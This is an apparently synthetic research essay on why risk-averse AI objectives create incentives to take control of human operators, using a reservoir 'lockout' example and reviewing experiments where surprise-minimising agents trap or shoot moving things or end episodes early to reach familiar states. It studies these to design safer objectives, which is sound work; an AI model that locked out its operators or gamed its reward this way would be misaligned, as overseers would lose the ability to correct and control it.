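# Restricting which sources of variance a risk-averse agent may act to reduce

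## How a dislike of variance becomes a reason to take control

An agent is risk-averse when it will accept a lower average result in exchange for a more predictable one. Economists use the idea to explain why people buy insurance. Engineers build it into software that trades, drives or runs machinery, where one rare disaster can outweigh many ordinary successes. Risk aversion also appeals in AI safety because a system that dislikes gambles should be less inclined to take a reckless one. But an agent can make its results predictable in two quite different ways. It can pick actions that turn out much the same whatever happens, or it can take control of the things that make results vary, which are often people.

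Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, illustrate ordinary caution with two people planning dinner. Nate and Kate both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and both put their chance of getting a table there at about 50%. Nate takes that chance, while Kate books a table at the mediocre restaurant. Her caution is unobjectionable here. But if, going beyond the report's example, she could easily keep other diners off the street, the same caution would give her a reason to do so, and she would get the better dinner as well. Kate would then have a control incentive, which is a reason, arising from an agent's objective, to change a variable because changing it improves the agent's score.

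### Three ways to score a risky prospect

A risk measure assigns a single score to a distribution of outcomes, with lower scores for wider spread or worse bad tails. R is the return, the total reward the agent collects, and E[R] is its average.

The simplest measure subtracts a variance penalty:

score = E[R] − λ · Var(R)

The number λ sets how much average return the agent will give up to remove one unit of variance. At λ = 0 the agent is risk-neutral and considers only the average. *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (Di Castro, Oren and Mannor, 2019) uses a more general form, in which the agent is penalized once some function of the deviation from the mean exceeds a limit. Squaring the deviation gives the variance.

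Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, ignores the good outcomes and averages the bad ones. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give it in two steps. First find the value at risk, the smallest number z for which the chance of a return of z or less is at least ρ. Then average the returns at or below it:

CVaR = E[R | R ≤ VaR]

They usually set ρ between 0 and 10%. The example below uses 25%, so CVaR is the average over the worst quarter of cases. Théate and Ernst call mean-variance and CVaR the most popular risk criteria in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward.

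A third measure comes from expected-utility theory. The agent maximises the average of u(R) = −exp(−aR), with a > 0, a curve on which each further unit of return is worth less than the one before. Its score is easiest to read as a certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the agent would accept in place of the gamble:

CE = −(1/a) · ln E[exp(−aR)]

Under exponential utility, adding 10 to every outcome adds 10 to the certainty equivalent, so the agent's willingness to take a given gamble does not depend on its wealth. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, and some AI safety proposals treat it as a training target. For small a, the certainty equivalent is close to E[R] − (a/2)·Var(R), so exponential utility behaves much like a variance penalty. Di Castro and colleagues find the exponential form convenient to analyse but a poor fit for real problems.

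### The reservoir

Take an agent that manages a reservoir. The example, numbers included, comes from no published source; its use is that very different designs can face the same choice. The agent's return is 100 + W + H. W is the weather's contribution, +20 or −20. H is the contribution of the human operators, who open and close gates for reasons of their own, +40 or −40. All four values have even odds and the two sources are independent. The agent picks one of five options:

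- Wait, which is free.
- Open a spillway, which costs 5 and removes W from the return.
- Hold a reserve, which costs 10 and halves the effect of both W and H.
- Lock the operators out, which costs 5 and makes H = 0, since they can no longer act.
- Build a bypass, which costs 5. The operators still act, but the return no longer depends on what they do.

If the agent waits, the ±20 swing has variance 400 and the ±40 swing has variance 1,600. The swings are independent, so their variances add to 2,000. With λ = 0.02, the penalty is 40, which reduces the average of 100 to a score of 60. Lockout leaves only the variance from the weather, so the penalty is 8 and the average of 95 becomes a score of 87. The table gives the remaining scores, using a = 0.04 for exponential utility, which matches λ = 0.02 when risks are small.

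| Option | Equally likely returns | Mean | Variance | Risk score | Worst-quarter CVaR | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 40, 80, 120, 160 | 100 | 2,000 | 60 | 40 | 69.1 |
| Spillway | 55, 135 | 95 | 1,600 | 63 | 55 | 71.3 |
| Reserve | 60, 80, 100, 120 | 90 | 500 | 80 | 60 | 80.8 |
| Lockout | 75, 115 | 95 | 400 | 87 | 75 | 87.7 |
| Bypass | 75, 115 | 95 | 400 | 87 | 75 | 87.7 |

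A risk-neutral agent waits, because 100 is the best average on offer. Everything that speaks for lockout therefore comes from risk aversion alone.

An agent needs little risk aversion to prefer lockout to waiting. As λ rises from zero, lockout overtakes waiting at about 0.003, less than a sixth of the value in the table. The reserve overtakes waiting at about 0.007 and the spillway at 0.0125. Lockout, the precaution against the operators, comes first because they are the larger source of variance and removing it lowers the mean return no more than removing the weather's. If the weather swung by 40 and the operators by 20, the spillway would come first. Théate and Ernst score actions by a weighted sum of mean return and CVaR. On the reservoir, such an agent still prefers lockout to waiting unless the mean carries more than seven-eighths of the weight.

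The last two rows are identical because lockout and bypass produce the same distribution of returns, and that distribution is the only input to all three measures. It does not show which part of the spread came from rain and which from somebody's decision.

### Four premises, and where each one fails

The general argument behind the example has four premises. This way of setting it out is a reconstruction, with no single source behind it.

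1. The agent's score falls as the variance of its return rises.
2. People's choices cause some of that variance.
3. The agent can reduce it by acting on those people.
4. Doing so costs less than it gains.

If all four hold, the agent does better by controlling people than by leaving them alone, and if no other option does better still, that is what it will choose. It needs no hostility and no goal that concerns people at all. (The fable of the broom that keeps pouring water into a full cauldron, to be a little surer that it is full, has a similar logic.)

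The first premise fails for a risk-neutral agent, and it can fail for a CVaR agent when the variance is all on the upside. Suppose the operators contribute either nothing or +80. Waiting then yields 80, 120, 160 or 200, and lockout yields 75 or 115. Locking the operators out lowers the worst-quarter figure from 80 to 75, so a CVaR agent has no reason to do it. An agent with a variance penalty prefers lockout once λ passes about 0.028, even though waiting yields more in every combination of weather and operator behaviour. This preference violates monotonicity, the requirement that a prospect that is worse in every case must also score worse. Monotonicity is one of the four conditions that Di Castro and colleagues list for a "coherent" risk measure.

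Variance can also be a bad proxy for danger. Di Castro and colleagues give the example of a gambler who bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin until the money runs out, and they define risk as the chance of going broke within the next k bets. That risk is highest when the gambler has almost nothing left, but the variance is low then because the game will probably end soon. When the gambler has more than k dollars, the variance is at its maximum and the risk is zero. An agent that cared about ruin in this sense would often have no reason to reduce variance.

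The second premise can also fail, because people might not add to the variance. Their behaviour may be easy to predict, irrelevant to the return, or may cancel out some other disturbance. Suppose the operators still swing by 40, but always against the weather, contributing −40 in good weather and +40 in bad. The return is then 80 or 120, and waiting scores 92, ahead of the reserve at 88 and lockout at 87. The agent keeps its operators because they offset the weather's effect on the return. Real operators presumably do respond to the weather, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the assumption of independence.

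The third premise requires the agent to have a way to influence the operators. An agent that can only recommend gate settings has less influence than one that holds the passwords. Pressure can also make people harder to predict. If a lockout attempt provoked workarounds that left more than 350 of the operators' 1,600 units of variance in place, it would score below the reserve.

That leaves the price. Lockout removes a penalty of 32 for a cost of 5, and it would have to cost more than 12 before the reserve beat it. A designer might simply make interference expensive. The difficulty is that variance grows with the square of the stakes. At a cost of 13, lockout loses to the reserve by a point, 79 to 80. Now double every quantity in the example, the costs included: lockout costs 26 and wins, 142 to 140. A price that deters the agent at one scale can fail to deter it at a larger one. (CVaR grows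 in proportion to the stakes, so it escapes this particular problem.)

### Safer actions, hedges and control

A risk-averse agent can respond to variance in three ways. It can choose a safer action. It can hedge, reducing its exposure to an uncertain event without changing the event. It can also control the source of the variance, and only this third response creates the problem.

The reserve is a hedge because it halves the effect of rainfall and the operators' choices on the agent's return, while leaving the operators free to act as they like. The spillway is a hedge against the weather alone. Lockout is control because it removes the variance from the operators' choices by preventing them from choosing.

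Bypass is harder to classify. The operators go on making the same decisions, so under a literal reading of the definition the agent has only hedged. The operators might disagree, because their decisions no longer affect the return. Lockout removes the decisions themselves, and how far it differs morally from bypass depends on what else those decisions were for. A design that rules out only changes to H will still allow bypass.

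Controlling a source of variance is also not objectionable in itself. Seeding clouds to even out the rainfall would control a source too, but any objection to it would have nothing to do with the operators' authority over their own gates. So the restriction only needs to rule out control that targets people. In the reservoir, an agent that hedged freely but left the operators and their influence alone would hold the reserve and score 80. It would give up the seven points it could have gained by locking the operators out.

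### Experiments with agents rewarded for predictability

The closest experimental evidence comes from agents rewarded for predictability itself. The two main studies, from 2019 and 2021, used small simulated worlds, and neither trained an agent on CVaR or a variance-penalised return.

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, introduced surprise-minimising reinforcement learning. At each step the agent's reward is

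r(s_t) = log p_{t−1}(s_t)

where s_t is the current state and p_{t−1} is a probability model fitted to the states the agent has already met in that episode. Familiar states earn more. Over an episode, collecting this reward pushes down the entropy of the states visited, a measure of how widely they scatter. The policy also receives the model's current parameters, which lets it accept surprise now in exchange for calm later. In a maze with pursuing enemies, agents learned to search for the doors to a room that the enemies could not enter, though only after the researchers added a bonus for exploration.

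Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL in environments that become disorderly on their own: a small Tetris board, two scenes from the game Doom in which enemies throw fireballs, and a simulated humanoid on a cliff edge, a treadmill or a pedestal. They compared it with two curiosity methods, ICM and RND, which reward novelty, and an "oracle" trained on the true task reward. After 3,000 epochs, the SMiRL agent played Tetris near-perfectly, with no deaths, matching the oracle. The curiosity agents got worse over time because messier boards are more novel. The estimated entropy of the Tetris states was 5.2 for SMiRL, 17.1 for random play and 18.6 for RND. In Doom, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs, and on the pedestal the humanoid kept its footing while boxes flew at it.

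In experiments described in an appendix, the agent made its situation more predictable in ways the designers apparently hadn't intended. In Doom, it learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because dying returned it to a familiar starting state. It learned to dodge only after the researchers made it invulnerable. In Tetris, it stacked pieces in a single tower to finish quickly, until the researchers let the episode continue after a lost game.

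SMiRL assumes that the agent sees the whole state. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption and designed an agent, IC2, that cannot treat whatever is out of sight as calm. IC2 keeps updating a belief about the world, including the parts it cannot currently see, and earns reward when that belief resembles its earlier beliefs in the episode. They tested it in three settings. In a two-room grid, particles drift about one room until the agent tags them, which stops them permanently. In a 3D room, a box bounces around and the agent can freeze it or pin it to a wall. In a Doom arena, monsters approach and the agent can turn and shoot. Each method had 150 test runs, 50 for each of three random seeds.

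With no task reward, IC2 sought out and stopped the particles, captured the box, and shot the monsters. SMiRL, applied here to raw observations, tended to hide where nothing moved. A third agent, rewarded for gaining information about the current state, found the moving things and watched them without interfering. The comparison between this agent and IC2 matters most here, because they shared a world model and a training procedure but differed in the reward. IC2 was rewarded for things staying put as well as for knowing where they were, which led it to stop them rather than just watch.

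Rhinehart and colleagues write that several such robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable one another. Around living things, they add, an agent of this kind "may learn to trap or destroy them" unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more.

Later work partly supports the effect. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), a surprise minimiser placed in a field of randomly moving butterflies learned to catch them, which left fewer things moving. In a static maze, the same objective taught it to stand still. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) repeated both tests on the small 10-by-10 grids, with 15 seeds for each method. The surprise minimiser, SMiRL, caught 2.71 butterflies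 per episode, only slightly more than a random walker's 2.29 and fewer than the 3.26 caught by RND, which seeks novelty. SMiRL almost never solved the maze. The small grid may be a weak test, though, because Hugessen and colleagues found that avoiding butterflies there is as hard as catching them. Furutanpey and Dustdar's own agent has a penalty on the variance of its next state, which they connect to risk-averse control. But it behaved as a novelty-seeker in the butterfly field, where the penalty was switched off in 70% of training batches, so its behaviour there is weak evidence of what a variance penalty does on its own.

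In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to set hourly electricity prices for simulated office workers, adding a SMiRL bonus to its ordinary reward for low energy cost. They state that minimising the agent's surprise here amounts to minimising day-to-day changes in people's energy use. With a bonus weight of 0.12, the workers' consumption became steadier, and the agent reached its final policy after roughly 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without the bonus. Weights of 0.25 and above did worse than no bonus. Nothing went wrong here, since the agent could only set prices and steadier demand was the stated aim, but the predictability term did make the agent better at keeping the simulated workers' behaviour steady.

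These studies bear mostly on the third premise of the four-premise argument, that agents can discover without instruction that acting on a source of variance makes their environment more predictable. They are weaker evidence for the first premise, because a surprise minimiser dislikes variation in everything it represents, while a risk-averse agent dislikes only variation that affects its return. For example, a SMiRL agent might act on a butterfly that a CVaR agent would ignore. None of the studies had the agent interact with real people.

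The observer in Rhinehart and colleagues' experiment suggests that an agent's incentive to intervene depends on exactly what its objective counts. The reservoir example also shows that a rule based only on the distribution of returns cannot distinguish a drop in variance caused by hedging from one caused by locking the gates. The objective therefore needs some information about causes: who produced the variance, what the agent did to reduce it, or what would have happened otherwise. Can an objective use that information to allow safer actions and hedges but exclude control over people?

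## Counting only environment noise as risk

One way to build information about causes into an objective is to label each source of variance as human or environmental. The agent then takes a plain average over what people might do and applies its risk measure only to environment noise, the randomness that comes from no one's decision. It is still averse to an unpredictable river, but it isn't penalized for unpredictable operators as long as their average contribution stays the same.

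With H for the human choices and W for the environment, the score is

score = E_H[ρ_W(R | H)]

where ρ is any risk measure. For each thing the operators might do, ρ scores the spread that the weather causes. The agent then averages those scores over the operators' choices. If ρ is a variance penalty, the law of total variance shows what the design keeps and what it drops:

Var(R) = E[Var(R | H)] + Var(E[R | H])

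The first term is the spread that remains once the operators' choice is known, averaged over their choices. The second is the spread that comes from the choice itself. An ordinary risk-averse agent pays for both terms. This one pays for the first:

score = E[R] − λ · E[Var(R | H)]

In the reservoir example, the two terms for waiting are 400 and 1,600, so the penalty falls from 40 to 8. With λ = 0.02 and a = 0.04 as before, the other options change as follows.

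| Option | Mean | Variance from weather | Risk score | Worst-quarter CVaR | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 400 | 92 | 80 | 92.7 |
| Spillway | 95 | 0 | 95 | 95 | 95.0 |
| Reserve | 90 | 100 | 88 | 80 | 88.1 |
| Lockout | 95 | 400 | 87 | 75 | 87.7 |
| Bypass | 95 | 400 | 87 | 75 | 87.7 |

The agent opens the spillway and leaves the operators alone. Lockout doesn't reduce the risk from weather, so it scores lower than waiting by exactly its penalty of 5 at every value of λ. Under the ordinary risk score, lockout beat waiting once λ exceeded about 0.003. In this example, the split completely removes the motive for lockout that risk aversion had created.

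### Separate risk operators in Markov games

The theory of Markov games already includes a way to make such a split. In these games, several agents act at once, and their joint action determines the next state with some randomness. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) gives each player two risk operators, one for the randomness in the other players' actions (policy risk) and one for the randomness in how the state then changes (environment risk). The formulas are clearest in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025), which uses a version for games with no fixed end.

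Both operators appear in a single Bellman step, the calculation that derives the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it. The environment comes first. For each joint action a in state s,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · inf_P̃ { E_{s′∼P̃}[V(s′)] + D_env(P̃, P(·|s, a)) }

Here r is the immediate reward, γ discounts the future, and P is the true distribution over next states. The agent values the future as if an adversary could swap P for a worse distribution P̃, but had to pay D_env for the distortion. "Inf" means that the adversary picks the distortion that hurts most after paying. Next come the other players:

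V(s) = inf_p { E_p[Q(s, a)] + D_pol(p, π₋ᵢ(s)) }

The agent draws its own action from its policy, and π₋ᵢ is the other players' actual policy. The adversary may replace it with p, again at a price. (The full version subtracts a further term that makes each player choose a little noisily, as people do.)

If the penalty for distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by a number τ, each operator becomes the exponential certainty equivalent of the previous section, with a = τ. The divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. As τ approaches zero, the penalty for any distortion grows without limit and the operator becomes a plain average. In their review *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues (2024) call exponential reward the most frequently used measure in risk-sensitive control, finance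 and operations research.

The reservoir example can be worked by hand as a one-step game with τ = 0.04 and no discounting. If the agent waits and the operators contribute −40, the weather makes the return 40 or 80, and the environment operator reduces the average of 60 to 52.7. If they contribute +40, it reduces the average of 140 to 132.7. The policy operator then combines 52.7 and 132.7. With the same τ it gives 69.1, the value waiting had under ordinary exponential utility. With a plain average it gives 92.7. Lockout scores 87.7 either way because it leaves the policy operator nothing to combine. The agent therefore locks the operators out if the policy operator uses τ = 0.04, and waits if it uses a plain average.

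Making that operator neutral to remove a motive for control adapts methods developed for other purposes, in which players stay risk-averse about one another. Mazumdar and colleagues wanted equilibria that a computer can find. Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, are intractable to compute in general, but equilibria among players who are suitably risk-averse and a little noisy are tractable whatever the payoffs. Levels of risk aversion and noise within the tractable range could also reproduce people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1%. Zhang and Mazumdar wanted a learning rule that provably converges. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extended the method to very large state spaces, emphasizing policies that small estimation errors do not drastically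 change.

Gonzales and colleagues separate the two risks because they consider them "fundamentally different". Opponents change their strategies over time, while the environment, though random, follows fixed rules. This distinction concerns learning and has no bearing on who ought to control whom. Two other features of this literature are closer to the design. Mazumdar and colleagues exempt one source of variance, since their players are not averse to the randomness of their own moves. Without that exemption, an equilibrium may not exist. They also note that earlier work on robust multi-agent learning guarded only against environmental uncertainty and not against opponents' strategies, which is roughly what the reservoir agent needs.

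### Separate risk levels in StarCraft

DRIMA, a method that Son, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022, also divides risk by source, but within a cooperating team. According to *RiskQ* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2023), it distinguishes cooperation risk, which comes from teammates, from environmental risk. It then builds the team's return distribution from the individual agents' distributions, using a function that never decreases when one agent's value increases.

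Shen and colleagues compared DRIMA with their own method, RiskQ, by rerunning DRIMA's evaluation in a three-against-five battle in the combat game StarCraft II. In one version, agents explore heavily during training, so each must allow for erratic teammates. In another, agents are penalized for lost health, which can trap a team in second-best tactics. In the third, one agent acts at random half the time during testing. RiskQ did best in all three. In the game's standard battles, DRIMA caught up with RiskQ on one map but took much longer to learn. Because the two methods also differ in how they combine the agents' returns, these comparisons are only weak evidence of how well the division of risk itself works.

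Shen and colleagues also proved that, when actions are ranked by CVaR, DRIMA does not guarantee that the agents' individual best actions combine into the team's best joint action. In their counterexample, two agents each choose between a sure 3 and an even chance of 5 or 0. The gamble averages 2.5, so each agent alone takes the sure 3. The team's return is the sum of the cubes of the two results, which satisfies DRIMA's requirement that the return never fall when an agent's result rises. The two gambles win or lose together. The team gets 54 if both agents take the sure 3 but averages 125 if both gamble. The example uses CVaR over all outcomes, which is just the mean, so the failure comes from how DRIMA combines the agents and would occur without any risk aversion. The counterexample is therefore not evidence against separating risks by source, and it does not apply to a single agent working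 among people.

DRIMA lets an agent have one attitude to the risks other agents cause and another to the risks of its environment. That idea applies here too, but DRIMA's agents were learning to win StarCraft battles with unreliable teammates, and nobody tested whether an agent would disable a teammate to make the battle more predictable.

### Control that pays on average

The design removes human choices from the risk term but leaves them in the mean. Suppose the operators contribute −50 or +30. The spread is as wide as before, but they now lower the return by 10 on average. Waiting scores 82, the reserve 83 and the spillway 85. Lockout scores 87 because excluding the operators also removes that average loss, and bypass scores the same.

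A risk-neutral agent would also lock the operators out here, because this raises the average from 90 to 95. Risk aversion therefore isn't the cause, and changing the risk measure won't help. Lockout beats the spillway once the operators reduce the average by more than 8. If the agent could use both at once, lockout would be worthwhile once the operators reduced the average by more than 5, the amount that lockout itself subtracts.

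This is probably the usual case. Operators who open gates for their own reasons are often protecting something the agent's return leaves out, such as a downstream fishery, and this usually lowers the return a little. Removing this motive would take a different design, in which the agent disregards its own influence on what people do.

### Dividing variance that people and weather produce together

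In the reservoir example, the return is a sum of independent parts, so there is only one sensible way to divide its variance. This isn't true in general. In a variant of the example, the weather matters only when the operators open a certain gate, which they do at random half the time. The return is 120 or 80 when the gate is open and 100 when it is shut, and the total variance is 200.

How much of that variance is attributed to the weather depends on the order of averaging. One method calculates the variance due to weather for each gate position, then averages the results. The variance is 400 when the gate is open and zero when it is shut, so the average is 200. This attributes all of the variance to the weather and none to the operators, since their choice does not change the mean. The other method averages over the gate positions first, which gives 110 in good weather and 90 in bad weather,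 a variance of 100. This attributes half of the variance to the weather and the remaining 100 to the operators.

| | Weather's share | Operators' share | Score | Gain from keeping the gate shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the gate, then measure the weather | 200 | 0 | 96 | 4 |
| Average over the gate, then measure the weather | 100 | 100 | 98 | 2 |

Both calculations are correct. The law of total variance holds in either order and provides no basis for choosing between them. The disputed 100 comes from the interaction between the gate and the weather, and it would disappear if either stopped varying.

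The choice of accounting matters because the agent can also keep the gate shut by force. Under the first accounting, doing so removes 200 units of "weather" risk and is worth up to 4 points, as much as it would be to an ordinary risk-averse agent, so the design gives the operators no protection. Under the second, the incentive is half as large. In both cases, the agent takes a decision away from people, and the accounting records this as a reduction in weather risk.

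The Markov-game operators count risk in the first way. They fix everyone's action, apply the environment operator, and only then combine the results across the other players' choices. So replacing the policy operator with a plain average does not reduce the agent's incentive to hold the gate shut.

The disagreement can widen when people's choices depend on the weather. In the earlier variant where the operators always offset the weather, the return is 80 or 120. Knowing their choice also reveals the weather, so no environmental variance remains. But if the agent averages over the operators' choices separately for each kind of weather, the environment accounts for all 400 units of variance. A designer would face some version of this problem wherever people respond to conditions.

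The gate is a toy example, but many real decisions resemble it. A captain who sails in winter, or a manager who approves a launch, exposes to the environment something that would otherwise have been safe. It is unclear what "the environment's share" of the risk would mean in these cases, and an agent that dislikes that share has a reason to prevent the decision.

### People who turn up in the environment

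Even where the arithmetic is clear, someone must tell the agent which sources of variance are human. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin et al., 2023) surveys 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and classifies the 178 risks found in them. One attribute it records is the source of a risk, which can be the agent itself (through its own ignorance, for example), another actor such as a person or robot, or the environment. The paper treats source as an "external" attribute because nobody can work it out from the model's states and transitions without knowing what those states stand for in the world.

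Their scheme also assigns each risk a single source, its main cause. That works when a car swerves into the agent's lane, but it would not settle the case of the gate. Of the 178 risks, 151 came from the environment, 16 from another actor and 11 from the agent itself. Designers who start from existing models will therefore find few risks already labelled as having a human source.

A standard single-agent model does not distinguish environment noise from variance caused by other agents. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that their games reduce to ordinary risk-sensitive learning if one treats the other agents as part of an unknown environment. A reservoir agent that sees only the water level each morning treats the operators this way, because whatever they did overnight appears as a random change in the level.

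Careful record-keeping reduces the problem but does not remove it, because human choices also affect later states. Suppose tomorrow's crew is equally likely to be cautious or bold, and that a cautious crew always contributes −40 and a bold one +40. The agent's model correctly describes how each crew behaves and logs every action. Given the crew, there is no policy risk. But in the model, which crew turns up is a random transition to the next state, so the environment operator penalises that uncertainty in full. Waiting falls back to 60, and the agent chooses lockout, which scores 87.

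A better model of people could weaken the protection that the design gives them. As an agent gets better at predicting people from their mood, training or place on the rota, it may attribute less of the variance in their behaviour to free choice and more to facts about the world that it does not yet know.

The agent chooses lockout if it misclassifies more than a quarter of the operators' 1,600 units of variance as environmental. When it misclassifies a fraction f, the spillway scores 95 − 32f, while lockout still scores 87.

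People can also change how noisy the environment is. In Mazumdar and colleagues' own experiment, two agents cross a six-by-six grid beside a cliff. A move goes in the intended direction 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time when the agents are within one square of each other. The slips are environment noise, but being near another agent makes them more likely. In the more risk-averse of two trained policies, the second agent kept out of the first one's path and never reached its own goal. Both of that policy's operators were risk-averse, so the result does not isolate the effect of environment risk. But even if the second agent had averaged over the first one's choices, the extra slips would still have counted in its score, giving it a reason to keep its distance. These agents could only move around the grid. An agent able to fence the other in could have avoided the extra slips and still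 reached its goal.

### Losing the hedge against human error

The last difficulty arises even when the design works as intended. People make dangerous mistakes, and an agent that takes a plain average over their behaviour gives those mistakes no more weight than their expected harm.

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the driver in the next lane cuts in, causing a loss of 1,000, and that slowing down prevents the collision at a loss of 2. The expected loss from keeping speed is 1, so an agent that considers only the average loss doesn't slow down. An agent with an ordinary variance penalty at λ = 0.02 would add a penalty of about 20 and slow down. Slowing down is a harmless precaution that doesn't restrict the other driver. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found that risks with death as the worst case came up most often in self-driving and medicine, and much of the danger on the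 road comes from other people's driving.

The same thing happens in the reservoir. If the operators' swing grew from 40 to 400, the spillway would still score 95, even though its return would be either −305 or 495. Halving that swing does not raise the reserve's score. Under the ordinary risk score, the reserve was the best option that respected the operators' authority, but this design ranks it below waiting.

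An obvious compromise, in the spirit of DRIMA's separate treatment of the two risks, is to count human variance at a lower rate instead of ignoring it. Keep the weather's λ at 0.02 and give the operators' variance its own weight, h. The scores become:

- Spillway: 95 − 1,600h
- Reserve: 88 − 400h
- Lockout and bypass: 87

The agent opens the spillway when h is below 0.005, and locks the operators out or builds the bypass when h is above 0.005. It never chooses the reserve, because any weight on human variance high enough to make the reserve better than the spillway makes lockout better still. If the weather's weight rises above 0.025, the agent chooses the reserve for some range of h. At a weight of 0.03, that range is about 0.007 to 0.01. A designer might find the range when the agent has five options with known prices. This would be much harder when the agent can discover new options, because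 a cheaper way of controlling the operators would eliminate the range.

Changing the weight cannot improve on this, because h gives the same weight to a unit of human variance whether the agent removes it with a hedge or with a lockout.

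## Caution about ignorance but not about chance

A designer can also divide variance according to whether more information would remove it. An agent that does not know a coin's bias faces epistemic uncertainty, which it can reduce by tossing the coin many times. Once it knows the bias, the result of the next toss is still uncertain, and this remaining uncertainty is called aleatoric. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe epistemic uncertainty as the kind "which can be explained away given enough data". An agent can have epistemic uncertainty about its goal as well as about the facts, since it may not know what the people it works for want.

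An agent averse only to its own ignorance has a reason to learn, or to stay away from what it does not understand. It gains nothing directly from making a known gamble less variable. With M for a hypothesis about the facts or the goal, its score is

score = ρ_M(E[R | M])

The agent averages outcomes over chance within each hypothesis, then applies the risk measure ρ across those averages. Reversing the order gives E_M[ρ(R | M)], the average across hypotheses of the risk within each one. That score penalises risk from chance but not uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, so the agent would still have the motive for control.

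If ρ is a variance penalty, the law of total variance applies again, now separating ignorance from chance, and the agent pays only for ignorance:

score = E[R] − λ · Var_M(E[R | M])

In the reservoir example, the agent knows the odds for both the weather and the operators. It has only one hypothesis, so the penalty is zero and each option's score is its mean. Waiting scores 100 and lockout scores 95, so the agent leaves the operators alone. It also leaves the spillway shut, whereas an agent that counted only environment noise would open it.

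### Separate weights for ignorance and chance

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, gave each kind of uncertainty its own weight. They trained a neural network to predict how a system responds to the agent's actions. The network's internal weights are uncertain, which represents ignorance, and it also receives a random input, which represents chance. The agent minimises

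E[C] + Σ_t √(β² · epistemic variance of c_t + γ² · aleatoric variance of c_t)

where c_t is the cost at step t and C is the total. Setting γ to zero gives the design considered here. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) proposed a criterion of that kind, which ignores aleatoric risk altogether.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the weights on two simulators, learning from a fixed batch of past data. On an industrial benchmark, penalising ignorance alone gave the best trade-off between average cost and model bias, the gap between predicted and real costs. Adding a penalty on chance worsened that trade-off. On a wind turbine simulator, the best policies also had a substantial penalty on chance (γ = 7.5), which Depeweg and colleagues attribute to the strong effect of turbulence on average cost. Dropping the penalty on chance can therefore lead to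 worse results even for a designer who cares only about average cost.

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) presents 1R2R, a method designed to penalise both ignorance and chance. It learns several models of the environment from a fixed dataset, merges them into one and applies a risk measure to the merged model's predictions. If each model has noise of size σ_A and the models disagree by σ_E, the variance of the next state's value is proportional to σ_A² + σ_E². A single penalty therefore keeps the agent away from both actions missing from the data and actions with erratic results. This is simpler than handling ignorance and chance separately, and Rigter and colleagues report that 1R2R outperformed existing methods on risk-sensitive objectives in environments with real randomness. In the reservoir example, however, a single penalty on total variance brings back the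 original preference for lockout.

Keeping ignorance separate makes long-range planning harder. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study the general form of the design, in which the risk measure covers unknown transition probabilities and the agent takes a plain average over everything else. They find that, under their assumptions, dynamic programming, the standard way of planning by repeated Bellman steps, works only if the agent considers the worst hypothesis, the best hypothesis or the plain average. CVaR across hypotheses is none of these, so an agent using it must track extra information or search for a policy another way.

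### Uncertainty about the goal

BROIL, introduced by Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, applies CVaR to uncertainty about what people want. The agent watches demonstrations of a task and works out how probable each reward function is in the light of them. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

k · E_G[V(π, G)] + (1 − k) · CVaR_G[V(π, G)]

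Here V(π, G) is the expected return of policy π if G is the true goal, and k, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the plain average. Since V already averages over chance, only variation in V across goals counts as risk.

In one test, the agent had to decide when to replace the parts of ageing machines, with 2,000 sampled reward functions expressing its uncertainty about the costs. With k = 1 it never replaced anything, because that cost less on average. With k = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and did so at random in two of the younger states. The objective does not penalise randomness, so the agent can use it to hedge between hypotheses about the costs.

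In another test, a demonstration suggested that red squares on a grid were worse than white ones but not how much worse. An agent that optimised the average reward function cut through the red squares. A cautious agent that compared its results with the demonstrator's avoided them, but a cautious agent that considered only its own expected return still crossed one, because white squares might be bad too. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) later extended the method beyond small problems with known dynamics.

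### Pessimism and precedent

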